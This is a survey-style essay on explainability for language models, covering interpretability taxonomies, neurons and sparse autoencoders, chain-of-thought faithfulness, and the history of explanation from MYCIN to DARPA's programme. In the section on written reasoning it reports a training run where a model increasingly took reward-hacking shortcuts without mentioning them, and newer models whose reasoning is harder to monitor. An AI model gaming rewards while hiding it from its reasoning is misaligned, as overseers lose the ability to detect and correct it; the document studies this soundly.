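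Global explanations are even harder to produce for a general language model. The lender's formula has four kinds of applicant to average over, but a language model accepts any text, so there is no obvious set of inputs to use.

### Taxonomies made for language models

Zhao and colleagues' *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) first sorts explanations by how people adapt the model to a task. In traditional fine-tuning, developers train a model on a large body of unlabelled text and then on labelled examples of one task. This has worked well for medium-sized models, typically of up to a billion parameters, such as BERT. In prompting, users describe the task in words.

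The survey divides explanations of fine-tuned models into the usual local and global types. *Towards detecting unanticipated bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the survey's prompting branch as an attempt to get models to explain their decisions by prompting them, just as people prompt them to do tasks. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) mentions another group, for assistant models, that covers the effects of fine-tuning, the causes of made-up answers and the model's uncertainty.

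The division matches what researchers were doing with each kind of model, but the two paradigms can overlap. The lender could fine-tune a model on old applications and then prompt it, and anyone with the weights could compute gradients under either paradigm. The word "global" also has a different meaning in this scheme, where it includes accounts of what single neurons or layers contribute, whereas a global explanation of the lender's formula covers all applicants.

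*Towards Transparent AI* (2025) sorts explanation methods by the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Encoder-only models represent a complete text, decoder-only models write one token at a time, and encoder-decoder models represent a text and then write one. This refines the model-type dimension. It is useful for methods that rely on a part found in only one design, such as the attention that links an encoder to a decoder, but less useful for gradient-based methods, which work on all three. Most current chatbots are decoder-only, so a lender choosing a method for one would find nearly all the candidates in the same class.

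*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) focuses on decoder-only models and starts with their components. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, a small network that processes the information at each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which the final step converts into probabilities for the next token. The primer then covers techniques for analysing these parts, followed by the mechanisms that researchers have found. This approach suits an engineer who wants to know what a given part does better than it suits Applicant A, who has no reason to ask about attention heads.

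Other schemes sort explanations by what they attribute an output to. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes attribution to the words and sentences of the input, the knowledge inside the model, and the training samples. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* similarly separates input, concept and training-data attribution. An explanation of A's refusal might cite "£9,000" in the input, an internal concept of heavy debt, or old loan decisions in the training data.

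This scheme seems the most useful for newcomers because each class corresponds to a question people ask. The third class still needs to be divided further. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes retrieving the training examples whose internal representations are most similar to that of the output. An example can resemble the output without having caused it, since the model might have written the same thing without that example. Influence functions address the causal question by estimating how the model would respond to changes in its training data.

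Moshkovitz and colleagues wrote earlier that no known design makes language models interpretable, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from August 2026, sets out the components for building an interpretable model.

Some recent surveys repeat the problems of older taxonomies. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) finds no universal taxonomy and lists four recurring groups: attention-based, gradient-based, feature attribution and example-based. It notes that these groups overlap. For example, gradients are one way to compute feature attributions. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a local explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model near one input, as in LIME. It then lists the model's own written reasoning as a local explanation, which doesn't fit the definition because written reasoning isn't a function that can be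 run on other inputs.

### Neurons, features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability studies the algorithms that a network uses internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires the analysis to examine the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on those internals. Researchers can switch a component off (ablation), replace its activation with the one from another input (patching) or push activations in a chosen direction (steering).

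SHAP and LIME fail the first condition. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as "mentions debt", from a layer's activations. It meets the first condition but not the second, because the information may be present without the network using it. If researchers then change the activations along the direction that the probe found, and the output changes, the analysis becomes mechanistic, so the label depends partly on how the method is used.

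The simplest unit of analysis is the neuron. In a transformer, the term usually means a hidden unit of an MLP block, which multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A neuron is hard to interpret if it responds to unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons uses each neuron for several concepts.

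Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very long list. In its basic form, training minimises

‖a − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where a is the vector of activations, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength. The first term penalises errors in reproducing the activations, and the second penalises using many features.

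In an invented layer with two neurons, debt produces the activations (1, 0), wages (0, 1) and rent (0.7, 0.7). The autoencoder can still give each topic its own feature by using three directions. But a text about both debt and wages produces (1, 1), which the autoencoder can describe as debt 1 and wages 1, with a penalty of 2λ, or as rent 1.43, with a penalty of 1.43λ. Both descriptions reproduce the activations, so the wrong one scores better under the formula because its penalty is lower. Such coincidences are rarer in real layers, which have thousands of neurons, but Barez and colleagues list several known faults, including features that change when training restarts from different random numbers.

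A circuit is a group of neurons, features or attention heads whose connections carry out one step of a computation. In the lender's model, one neuron might respond to debts and another to large sums, and both might activate a third that makes "Refuse" more likely. To test this, a researcher could replace the third neuron's activation with its value for applicant B. If the answer changed to "Approve", the neuron would matter to the decision, but the rest of the circuit could still be wrong. Barez and colleagues point out that changing a behaviour by intervention is much weaker evidence than identifying its precise mechanism.

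The usual dimensions handle these units unevenly.

| Unit | Stage | Model type | Scope | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron with a description | Unclear | Model-specific | Unclear | Concept |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Post hoc | Model-specific | Unclear | Concept, from a surrogate |
| Circuit | Post hoc | Model-specific | Usually a cohort of prompts | None of the usual kinds |

Model type is the clearest criterion, because all three methods need access to the network's internals. However, a procedure can apply more widely than its result. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on almost any neural network, but each autoencoder fits only the activations it was trained on.

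Neurons are hard to classify by stage for the same reason as attention weights. A neuron is part of the model's own computation, but nobody designed it to be readable, and researchers describe it by studying it afterwards. Moshkovitz and colleagues count all of mechanistic interpretability as post hoc. That is reasonable for trained networks in general, but developers can also plan for such analysis. Barez and colleagues describe ways to make a network's weights or attention sparse during training, which leaves fewer connections to trace.

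The scope question fails because it asks how many inputs an explanation covers and assumes that the explanation is about the whole model. A description of a neuron may hold for every input but cover only one of many thousands of neurons. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) treats mechanistic interpretability as a third level, alongside local and global. This keeps descriptions of neurons out of the local and global classes, which don't fit them, but a mechanistic explanation of one refusal would still be local. Asking separately how much of the model an explanation describes would handle both cases.

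Gilpin and colleagues' older distinction between what a network represents and how it processes an input works better for classifying the content of explanations than the newer lists do. Neurons and features describe representation, and circuits describe processing. A circuit isn't a feature attribution, a rule or an example, although a very simple one could be rewritten as a rule.

### The dispute over the right unit

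By 2023, researchers had largely given up on trying to interpret individual neurons. That year, the median neuron in a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in an Anthropic study, and in an OpenAI project only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had started the OpenAI project, argued that this pessimism was a mistake.

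Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is a neuron's positive or negative activations, counted separately. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise as a neuron grows during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". The three can look unrelated to someone who hasn't seen how the neuron developed.

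Cammarata also retracts older evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, and it became a standard example. Cammarata now says no later neuron uses that combination. After ordinary improvements to the same model's architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

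Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows how much the definition of a job matters. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. The neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs if judged by the topics that activate it, but it has one if judged by what it contributes to the output. By the standard of output, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

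Other work also supports using neurons to explain models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found in January that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how many activations matter in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those subnetworks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a neuron about Colorado, for example, is unlikely to be active in a random passage.

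Critics have mainly questioned how useful these findings are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that outsiders can't tell whether the findings apply to companies' unpublished architectures.

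These results are compatible because each neuron may be easy to describe even when the complete computation is far too long to read, like a weighted sum with thousands of visible weights. A lender who received 286,000 accurate descriptions for the single token "Refuse" would still need someone to pick out the few that mattered, and that selection could be wrong or misleading.

The choice of unit affects which objections apply. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the model's activations, so an explanation based on its features may describe the autoencoder rather than the model where the two differ. Rudin makes the same objection to surrogate models. Neurons are part of the model itself, so only the descriptions of them can be unfaithful, and using them requires no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected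 neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The argument may matter less to some laboratories than it once did. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable parts. The team now focuses more on work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

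### Written reasoning as an explanation

Language models can also supply explanations in words. Many write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before answering, and users can ask for reasons afterwards. Classified by format, both are textual explanations, as is a sentence listing applicant B's Shapley values. Anyone with the lender's formula can check those values, but when a language model writes "This applicant's debt is too high", the format does not show whether debt affected the decision.

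A language model's explanations of its own decisions fall into two classes by stage. Reasoning written before the decision becomes input for every later token, so it is part of the model's computation and can influence the answer. Reasons requested after the decision can't have influenced it. They resemble the written justifications that Lipton classed as post hoc, although the model that made the decision also writes them. Surveys that put "self-explanation" in a single class don't capture this difference.

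Reasoning that a model writes before its decision may still have little effect on that decision. The lender could test this by changing "the debt is high" to "the debt is low" in the middle of the model's reasoning and letting it continue. If the model still refused the loan, that step probably wasn't what led to the refusal. If it approved the loan, the step can affect the decision, but the reasoning might still omit other causes, such as the applicant's name.

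Omissions of this kind increased during a small training run that Google analysed to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning. The run wasn't part of any production model. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high training score without properly doing the task. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end, according to Google's October 2026 safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

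Terms related to reward hacking also became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of it in the model's solutions rose by 26%. Someone who only searched the reasoning for those terms would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so training pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop.

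This is good evidence that training can make written reasoning less faithful, but it comes from one small run and doesn't show how faithful such reasoning usually is. Even at the end of the run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that checking a model's reasoning can catch far more reward hacking than checking only its actions and outputs. A lender could reasonably check the reasoning for signs of discrimination, but shouldn't treat finding none as proof that the model didn't discriminate.

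Newer models may leave more of their reasoning out of their chain of thought. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models can put only a limited set of their internal representations into words, and that much more processing happens outside that set. If so, even a model trained to report everything it could would only partially explain its processing.

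The faithfulness of a model's written reasoning can change between versions of the model, while its classification in a taxonomy (local, textual) stays the same. Sokol and Flach's fact sheets could record test results alongside the categories, but for this kind of explanation someone would have to update the sheets after each round of training.

### Whether mechanistic interpretability is part of explainable AI

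Researchers disagree about how mechanistic interpretability relates to the rest of the field, partly because they use the term differently. In "Mechanistic?" (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe distinguish technical meanings, such as the study of causal mechanisms, from a cultural one, the work of a particular research community. Two groups could therefore do similar experiments, with only one calling its work mechanistic. Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, agree that researchers use the term inconsistently and offer their two conditions partly as a remedy.

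*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* includes mechanistic interpretability in explainable AI, and Moshkovitz and colleagues list it among post hoc methods, together with sparse autoencoders and chain-of-thought explanations. There is some historical support for this classification. Sparse autoencoders build on decades of earlier work on sparse coding, and Barez and colleagues compare the search for circuits to 1990s work that extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks, an approach the old rule-extraction taxonomy classed as "compositional".

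The argument for treating mechanistic interpretability separately is that it often has a different purpose. Much explainable AI is meant to help a user, a regulator or someone in applicant A's position. Many mechanistic researchers want to know how networks work, or to find dangerous behaviour that tests of outputs would miss. Moshkovitz and colleagues partly accept this distinction. They criticise methods that promise explanations to stakeholders, but exempt research on internals whose main goal is scientific understanding.

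The exemption is fair, but it applies to a project's goal and not to its methods. A researcher might study a debt neuron out of curiosity, and the lender might later cite that neuron to justify refusing A. The lender would then need to show that the neuron affected this decision and that A could understand the explanation, which the researcher may never have tested. Mechanistic interpretability belongs within explainable AI if an explanation is loosely defined as information that helps someone understand a model's outputs. Its researchers have more reason than most to keep a separate name, since an account of a network's internals can be good science even if it doesn't help A.

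## Explanation in AI before deep learning

The developers of the first AI programs with explanations had written each part by hand, so they knew what it did and only had to decide what to show. Researchers who study a language model's neurons have to work out what each one does, because the neurons' behavior comes from training.

### MYCIN's RULE, WHY and HOW commands

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system, in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. An expert system combines if-then rules, usually collected from specialists, with a program that applies them. One of MYCIN's rules used the gram stain, a laboratory test that sorts bacteria by how they take up a dye: if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8, where 1 means definite) that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism.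 It looked for rules that could achieve the goal, then tried to establish the facts those rules needed, from other rules or by asking the doctor.

Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, call explanation an early goal of the MYCIN project but say it would be misleading to describe it as a primary focus of the original design. They could not remember exactly when the idea arose, but their first journal article on MYCIN, in 1973, included some simple explanations. Shortliffe built the first explanation tool, a command called RULE, to help programmers find errors. It displayed, in the programming language LISP, the rule behind MYCIN's current question. The team then realised that an English version would partly justify the question to a doctor. Translation was fairly easy because the rules were combinations of about 60 standard components, each with an English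 template.

Also in 1973, Anthony Gorry published an essay about an MIT program that gave advice on acute kidney failure. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought experts needed to see the steps and facts behind its advice so that they could correct them. Buchanan and Shortliffe say the essay influenced them greatly, and explanation became a major focus of their work over the next two years. Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

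*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which MYCIN prompts a doctor to enter whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY, MYCIN displays that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists the facts already established, which are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and then displays the rule it is evaluating. Under this rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again moves up one level and shows that the category will be used to identify the organism.

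MYCIN's HOW command traces the reasoning in the opposite direction from WHY, showing how the program reached a conclusion. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 27. For the gram stain, which the doctor entered, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

These are local explanations from a model interpretable by design, as later surveys define those terms. Doctors could also ask about MYCIN's general knowledge, such as which drugs were candidates for treating *E. coli*. The answers were closer to global explanations.

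Buchanan and Shortliffe say that a survey of 200 physicians later confirmed their intuition that doctors would want explanations. But Teach and Shortliffe's paper on the survey, *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, reports 146 physicians, of whom 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing and 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors. They rated 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant from −2 to +2. Explaining its advice ranked first, at 1.42, while never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45.

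These doctors never had to choose between a program that explained its advice and one that was right more often, so their answers don't show that they valued explanation more than accuracy. The only two items about accuracy set the standard at perfection, which no human consultant can meet either. Teach and Shortliffe also admit that they can't generalise with certainty to doctors across the country, although they expected a national survey to give similar results.

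### What a trace of rules leaves out

MYCIN's explanations were faithful, because the program displayed the rules it was using, but they were of little help to students. William Clancey worked on GUIDON, a program meant to teach medicine from MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. A student who asked why could get only the rule itself. The reason is that the drug builds up in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth.

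MYCIN's rules did not include the reasons behind them, which Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, calls support knowledge. MYCIN also lacked explicit structural knowledge, such as which causes of meningitis are common and which are unusual, and an explicit strategy, or plan for what to consider first. Sometimes there was no strategy to explain, because MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in the order people had entered them. It could consider alcoholism before steroids, for example, only because the alcoholism rule had a lower number.

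Adding the missing support knowledge was difficult. Clancey found that physicians often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed, or did so slowly and tentatively. The experts didn't always have this knowledge in mind, so someone would have had to reconstruct some of it.

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, says developers left justifications out because a program can perform correctly without them, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Swartout worked on a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly excessive amounts. An older version explained its actions by translating its code into English. It reported that if a patient's calcium was above 10, it set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added the condition to a list of reasons. The last step is only bookkeeping, and a doctor could not learn from the explanation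 why calcium matters.

Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, used a second program to write the advisor and record the reasons for each step:

1. The developer supplies facts about the field. For example, high calcium and digitalis both make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can cause a dangerous rhythm.
2. The developer also supplies general principles, such as giving less of a drug to a patient with a condition that makes the drug more dangerous.
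3. Starting from the goal "administer digitalis", the automatic programmer applies the principles to the facts. It divides the goal into smaller ones until it reaches instructions that a computer can run.
4. It keeps the resulting tree of goals. If a doctor asks why the advisor wants to know something, XPLAIN finds the relevant step in the tree and states the facts and goals behind it.

When the new advisor asked for a patient's potassium level, the doctor could type "why?" and learn that low potassium and digitalis can both lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, so the program would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the doctor then asked the same question about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity.

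Like MYCIN's rules, the lender's formula leaves out the reasons behind it, since it contains no evidence that people with low debt are more likely to repay. XPLAIN could include such reasons only because its developer entered them before the program existed.

In informal trials of the older advisor in 1979, medical students and fellows asked how it calculated things and why it took certain actions. Some were also confused by its questions. One was unsure whether "stable" kidney function could mean function that was abnormal but not changing. XPLAIN could answer the users' how and why questions, but it could not detect this kind of misunderstanding.

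### Lacave and Díez's classification

*A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) classifies explanations by content, communication and adaptation. Content includes the subject of the explanation, which can be the evidence, the knowledge base or the reasoning in one case. It also includes the level, which is micro for a single rule and macro for the chain of rules from evidence to conclusion. Communication covers how users ask for explanations and how the system displays them. Adaptation is how far the system adjusts to what each user knows.

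| System | What it explains | Level | Updates its picture of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Knowledge base and reasoning | Micro | No |
| NEOMYCIN, Clancey's successor to MYCIN | Knowledge base and reasoning, including strategy | Micro and macro | No |
| XPLAIN | Knowledge base and reasoning | Macro | No |
| REX | Reasoning | Macro | No |
| Moore's reactive explanations | Knowledge base and reasoning | Micro or macro | Yes |

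Some of these entries are debatable. A doctor who kept typing WHY could see MYCIN's whole chain of rules, though only one rule at a time. XPLAIN's entry in the last column seems too harsh, because the program kept track of what it had already explained and shortened later answers accordingly.

The distinction between explaining the knowledge base and explaining the reasoning in one case closely resembles the modern one between global and local explanations. Later taxonomies have mostly dropped the category of adaptation. Lacave and Díez did not need to ask whether a method works on any model, because they reviewed only systems whose rules people could read.

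REX, a 1992 prototype developed by Wick and Thompson, raised the question of faithfulness long before the recent debate about post hoc explanations. Wick and Thompson treated explaining as a separate task from reasoning. They observed that people who explain a solution leave out many of the steps they took and may add arguments they didn't use to find it. REX therefore built its explanation from some of the expert system's reasoning and a separate body of knowledge. The explanation could be more coherent than MYCIN's chains of rules, but the user could no longer assume that everything in it had contributed to the result.

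### From written rules to learned models

Interest in explanation declined along with expert systems after the mid-1980s, according to Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021) in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Kulikowski (2019), in *Beginnings of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (AIM)*, blames the systems' decline on excessive commercial optimism and the cost of building and updating knowledge bases. Most physicians were also not ready to use the programs, partly because they had little time to spend at a computer. Kulikowski, who worked on an early expert system for glaucoma, says most medical expert systems ended up mainly as teaching tools.

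Explanations had therefore not been enough to get these programs into clinics, despite what doctors said in surveys. But poor explanations don't seem to have been the main reason for the decline. Some researchers kept working on explanation, and Lacave and Díez describe several new systems from the 1990s, including ones that planned a dialogue with the user.

Learning rules from examples could avoid much of the expense of writing them. In 1983 Ryszard Michalski, a pioneer of this approach, proposed that a learning program should produce descriptions similar to those a human expert might give after studying the same cases. People should be able to grasp each part as a single piece of information and put it into ordinary language. The lender's decision list meets this standard, while a neural network doesn't, even if it predicts repayment better.

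In 1988, Donald Michie set out three criteria for machine learning:

- **Weak:** the program uses examples to improve its performance on new cases.
- **Strong:** it also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** people can also use what it has learned to do the task better themselves.

A lender's neural network that predicts repayment more accurately after training on more records meets the weak criterion. A program that derives a decision list from those records meets the strong criterion too. It meets the ultra-strong criterion only if loan officers who study the list make better decisions without the program's help. This test is demanding because people may learn nothing useful from rules that are easy to read.

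Michie's criteria are cumulative, so performance comes first even in a scheme designed to encourage intelligibility. Most neural networks met only the weak criterion. In the 1990s, researchers tried to meet the strong criterion by extracting rules from trained networks. TREPAN, for example, extracted decision trees. MYCIN's developers had needed readable rules to build their system, whereas for neural network developers such rules were optional because the model already worked without them.

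### The DARPA programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year explainable AI programme in May 2017. Gunning and Aha (2019) say in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that earlier explanations had not met users' needs, because summarising a system's inner workings does not sufficiently explain it. They also say that the early systems were too brittle for the real world. Newer learning methods performed much better but were opaque. The programme aimed to make models more explainable while keeping their performance high, so explanation was again being added to systems that had already succeeded by other measures.

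The agency funded 11 teams to develop explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. The teams worked on two problems: helping intelligence analysts decide which of a program's findings to pursue, and helping operators decide when to rely on autonomous vehicles. DARPA grouped the techniques into three strategies:

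- **Deep explanation:** change a neural network so that it learns features people can understand, or train a second network to generate explanations.
- **Interpretable models:** use learning methods that produce more structured or causal models.
- **Model induction:** experiment with an opaque model and fit an understandable one to its behaviour, as LIME does.

These strategies cover both sides of the stage dimension, and deep explanation includes redesigned networks as well as added explainers. One team worked on explaining the decisions of driving software and a program that played the strategy game StarCraft II. Another tested which concepts a network relied on by adding them to its inputs or removing them, then presented the causes as a narrative.

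DARPA's evaluation plans were more thorough than anything in the MYCIN project. Teams were to compare people who used a system with full, partial or no explanations, as well as people who used an ordinary opaque system. They would measure whether users liked the explanations, understood the system, performed the task better and trusted the system to the right degree. These tests differed slightly from Michie's ultra-strong criterion, since DARPA's users still had the system to help them.

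Matt Turek of DARPA summarised the results in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides for an event in July 2021. He reported that the user studies had about 12,700 participants, of whom 10,800 took part without supervision, for example through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, and especially valuable in unusual cases.

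The slide with these conclusions cites a May 2019 report on the programme's first phase, so at least some of them may predate the final studies. They are also too general to show how large any benefits were. Still, they suggest that the doctors' preference for explanations in the MYCIN survey did not reliably indicate how much explanations would help them.

In one of the studies, radiologists saw examples chosen to explain how a program decided whether an X-ray showed a collapsed lung. They were better at predicting the program's answer than at identifying the condition. This is good evidence that they had learned something about the program, but not that they had improved at diagnosis.

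Turek also reports that letting users give advice to a system increased their trust significantly more than explanations alone. In 1973, Gorry had similarly wanted experts to see a program's reasoning so that they could correct it. Many later explanation methods leave out the correction step. For example, Applicant A can read a list of SHAP values but can't use it to correct the lender's model.

Methods developed for explanation can also improve accuracy. Guided Zoom, from a team at the University of California, Berkeley, checks whether the parts of an image that led to a decision match the evidence the network used for that class in training. It raised accuracy modestly, from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on pictures of aircraft.

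### When transparency became secondary

Explaining a system to its users was a secondary goal from the beginning. MYCIN's first explanation command was a debugging tool, and the developers of typical expert systems recorded the knowledge needed for performance but not the reasons behind it. Lacave and Díez found in 2004 that there was still little research on explanation compared with other areas of AI. Most expert systems at that time gave even worse explanations than MYCIN, whose first version was about 30 years old.

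Specialists supplied MYCIN's rules and had to be able to check and correct them, so the developers could hardly have built an accurate system that nobody understood. When training replaced handwritten rules, developers could improve a model's accuracy by testing its outputs without reading what it had learned, and having a readable model became secondary. Some researchers still resisted, including those in a 1990s study of pneumonia who decided against using a neural network on patients because they couldn't identify everything it had learned.

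MYCIN's developers adapted even the specialised mathematical code for calculating drug doses so that the program could explain its results. This took extra programming time but didn't reduce accuracy, and they never had a more accurate but opaque version that they could have chosen instead. The project therefore doesn't show whether they would have accepted lower accuracy in return for better explanations.

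## The case for putting performance first

Some researchers have defended on principle the practice of judging models by their outputs alone. Together, their reasons make the following case:

1. The most accurate models are opaque.
2. Testing can show that a model is reliable even if nobody understands it.
3. Developers can add explanations afterwards.
4. Developers should therefore pursue performance first.

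Few people have argued for every step, and some steps matter more than others. If testing can establish reliability, people need explanations only for other purposes, such as giving applicant A grounds to contest a refusal. If it can't, a lot depends on how good the added explanations are.

### The researchers who made the case

*Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) makes the fullest case for putting performance first. Leo Breiman, a statistician who had worked as a consultant for 13 years, estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed a simple formula for how nature produces the data, then interpreted the formula's weights. The other 2% treated nature as a black box and judged a model by how well it predicted new cases.

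Breiman thought readable weights often misled people. In records of 155 hepatitis patients, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) predicted survival with an error rate of 17.4%. Its weights suggested that variables 7 and 11 mattered most, but a model using only those two had an error rate of 22.9%. An earlier analysis had selected four other variables. When statisticians repeated that kind of analysis on 500 resampled versions of the data, none of the four was selected in more than 60% of them.

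Breiman advised readers to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". He scrambled the values of one variable at a time to understand an accurate model, and measured how much worse its predictions became. In today's terms, this is a global, model-agnostic, post hoc explanation.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from the history of AI. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers tried to build in what people knew about the task, and each time they lost to general methods that relied on search or learning and on ever cheaper computing power. Sutton doesn't mention interpretability, but the essay bears on it because the knowledge that specialists supplied made systems such as MYCIN readable. However, the lesson is about where a model's knowledge comes from, and a program can learn a short, readable list of rules from data. Sutton's examples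 therefore don't show that learned models have to be unreadable.

In an award talk at the NIPS conference in December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google said that machine learning had become alchemy, as Synced (2017) reported. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He added that researchers had neglected neural networks for over ten years because nobody could prove that training would succeed, although in practice it did.

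That dispute was about why training works in general. NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), held at a symposium on interpretable machine learning, was about whether people need to understand trained models. LeCun argued that they don't. By accounts of the debate, his main point was that testing is what counts in the end, and he gave the example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed long before anyone knew how it worked.

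The philosopher Alex John London developed the medical comparison in 2019. Doctors have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without knowing why it works, but treatments based on theories have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that trust in a medical model should rest on careful tests, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models would lead to more deaths.

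### Whether accurate models have to be opaque

Surveys often treat the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as an established fact. Speith called it well known in 2022 and put Rudin's dissent in a footnote. When DARPA announced its explainable AI programme, it illustrated the trade-off with a chart that placed neural networks highest for performance and lowest for explainability, and decision trees the reverse. Rudin objected in 2019 that the chart was not based on data and had no units on its axes.

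Breiman did have data. He compared single decision trees with random forests, in which many different trees vote on the answer. Four of his ten datasets gave these error rates:

| Task | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Identifying types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Recognising letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Reading handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction, and random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability. He called this conflict between interpretability and accuracy the Occam dilemma.

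Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that complex models have a large advantage only in problems without noise, where the input determines the outcome. A picture of a chair, for example, always contains a chair. In a noisy problem, two cases with the same inputs can have different outcomes. Two borrowers with identical records may differ in whether they repay because one of them falls ill.

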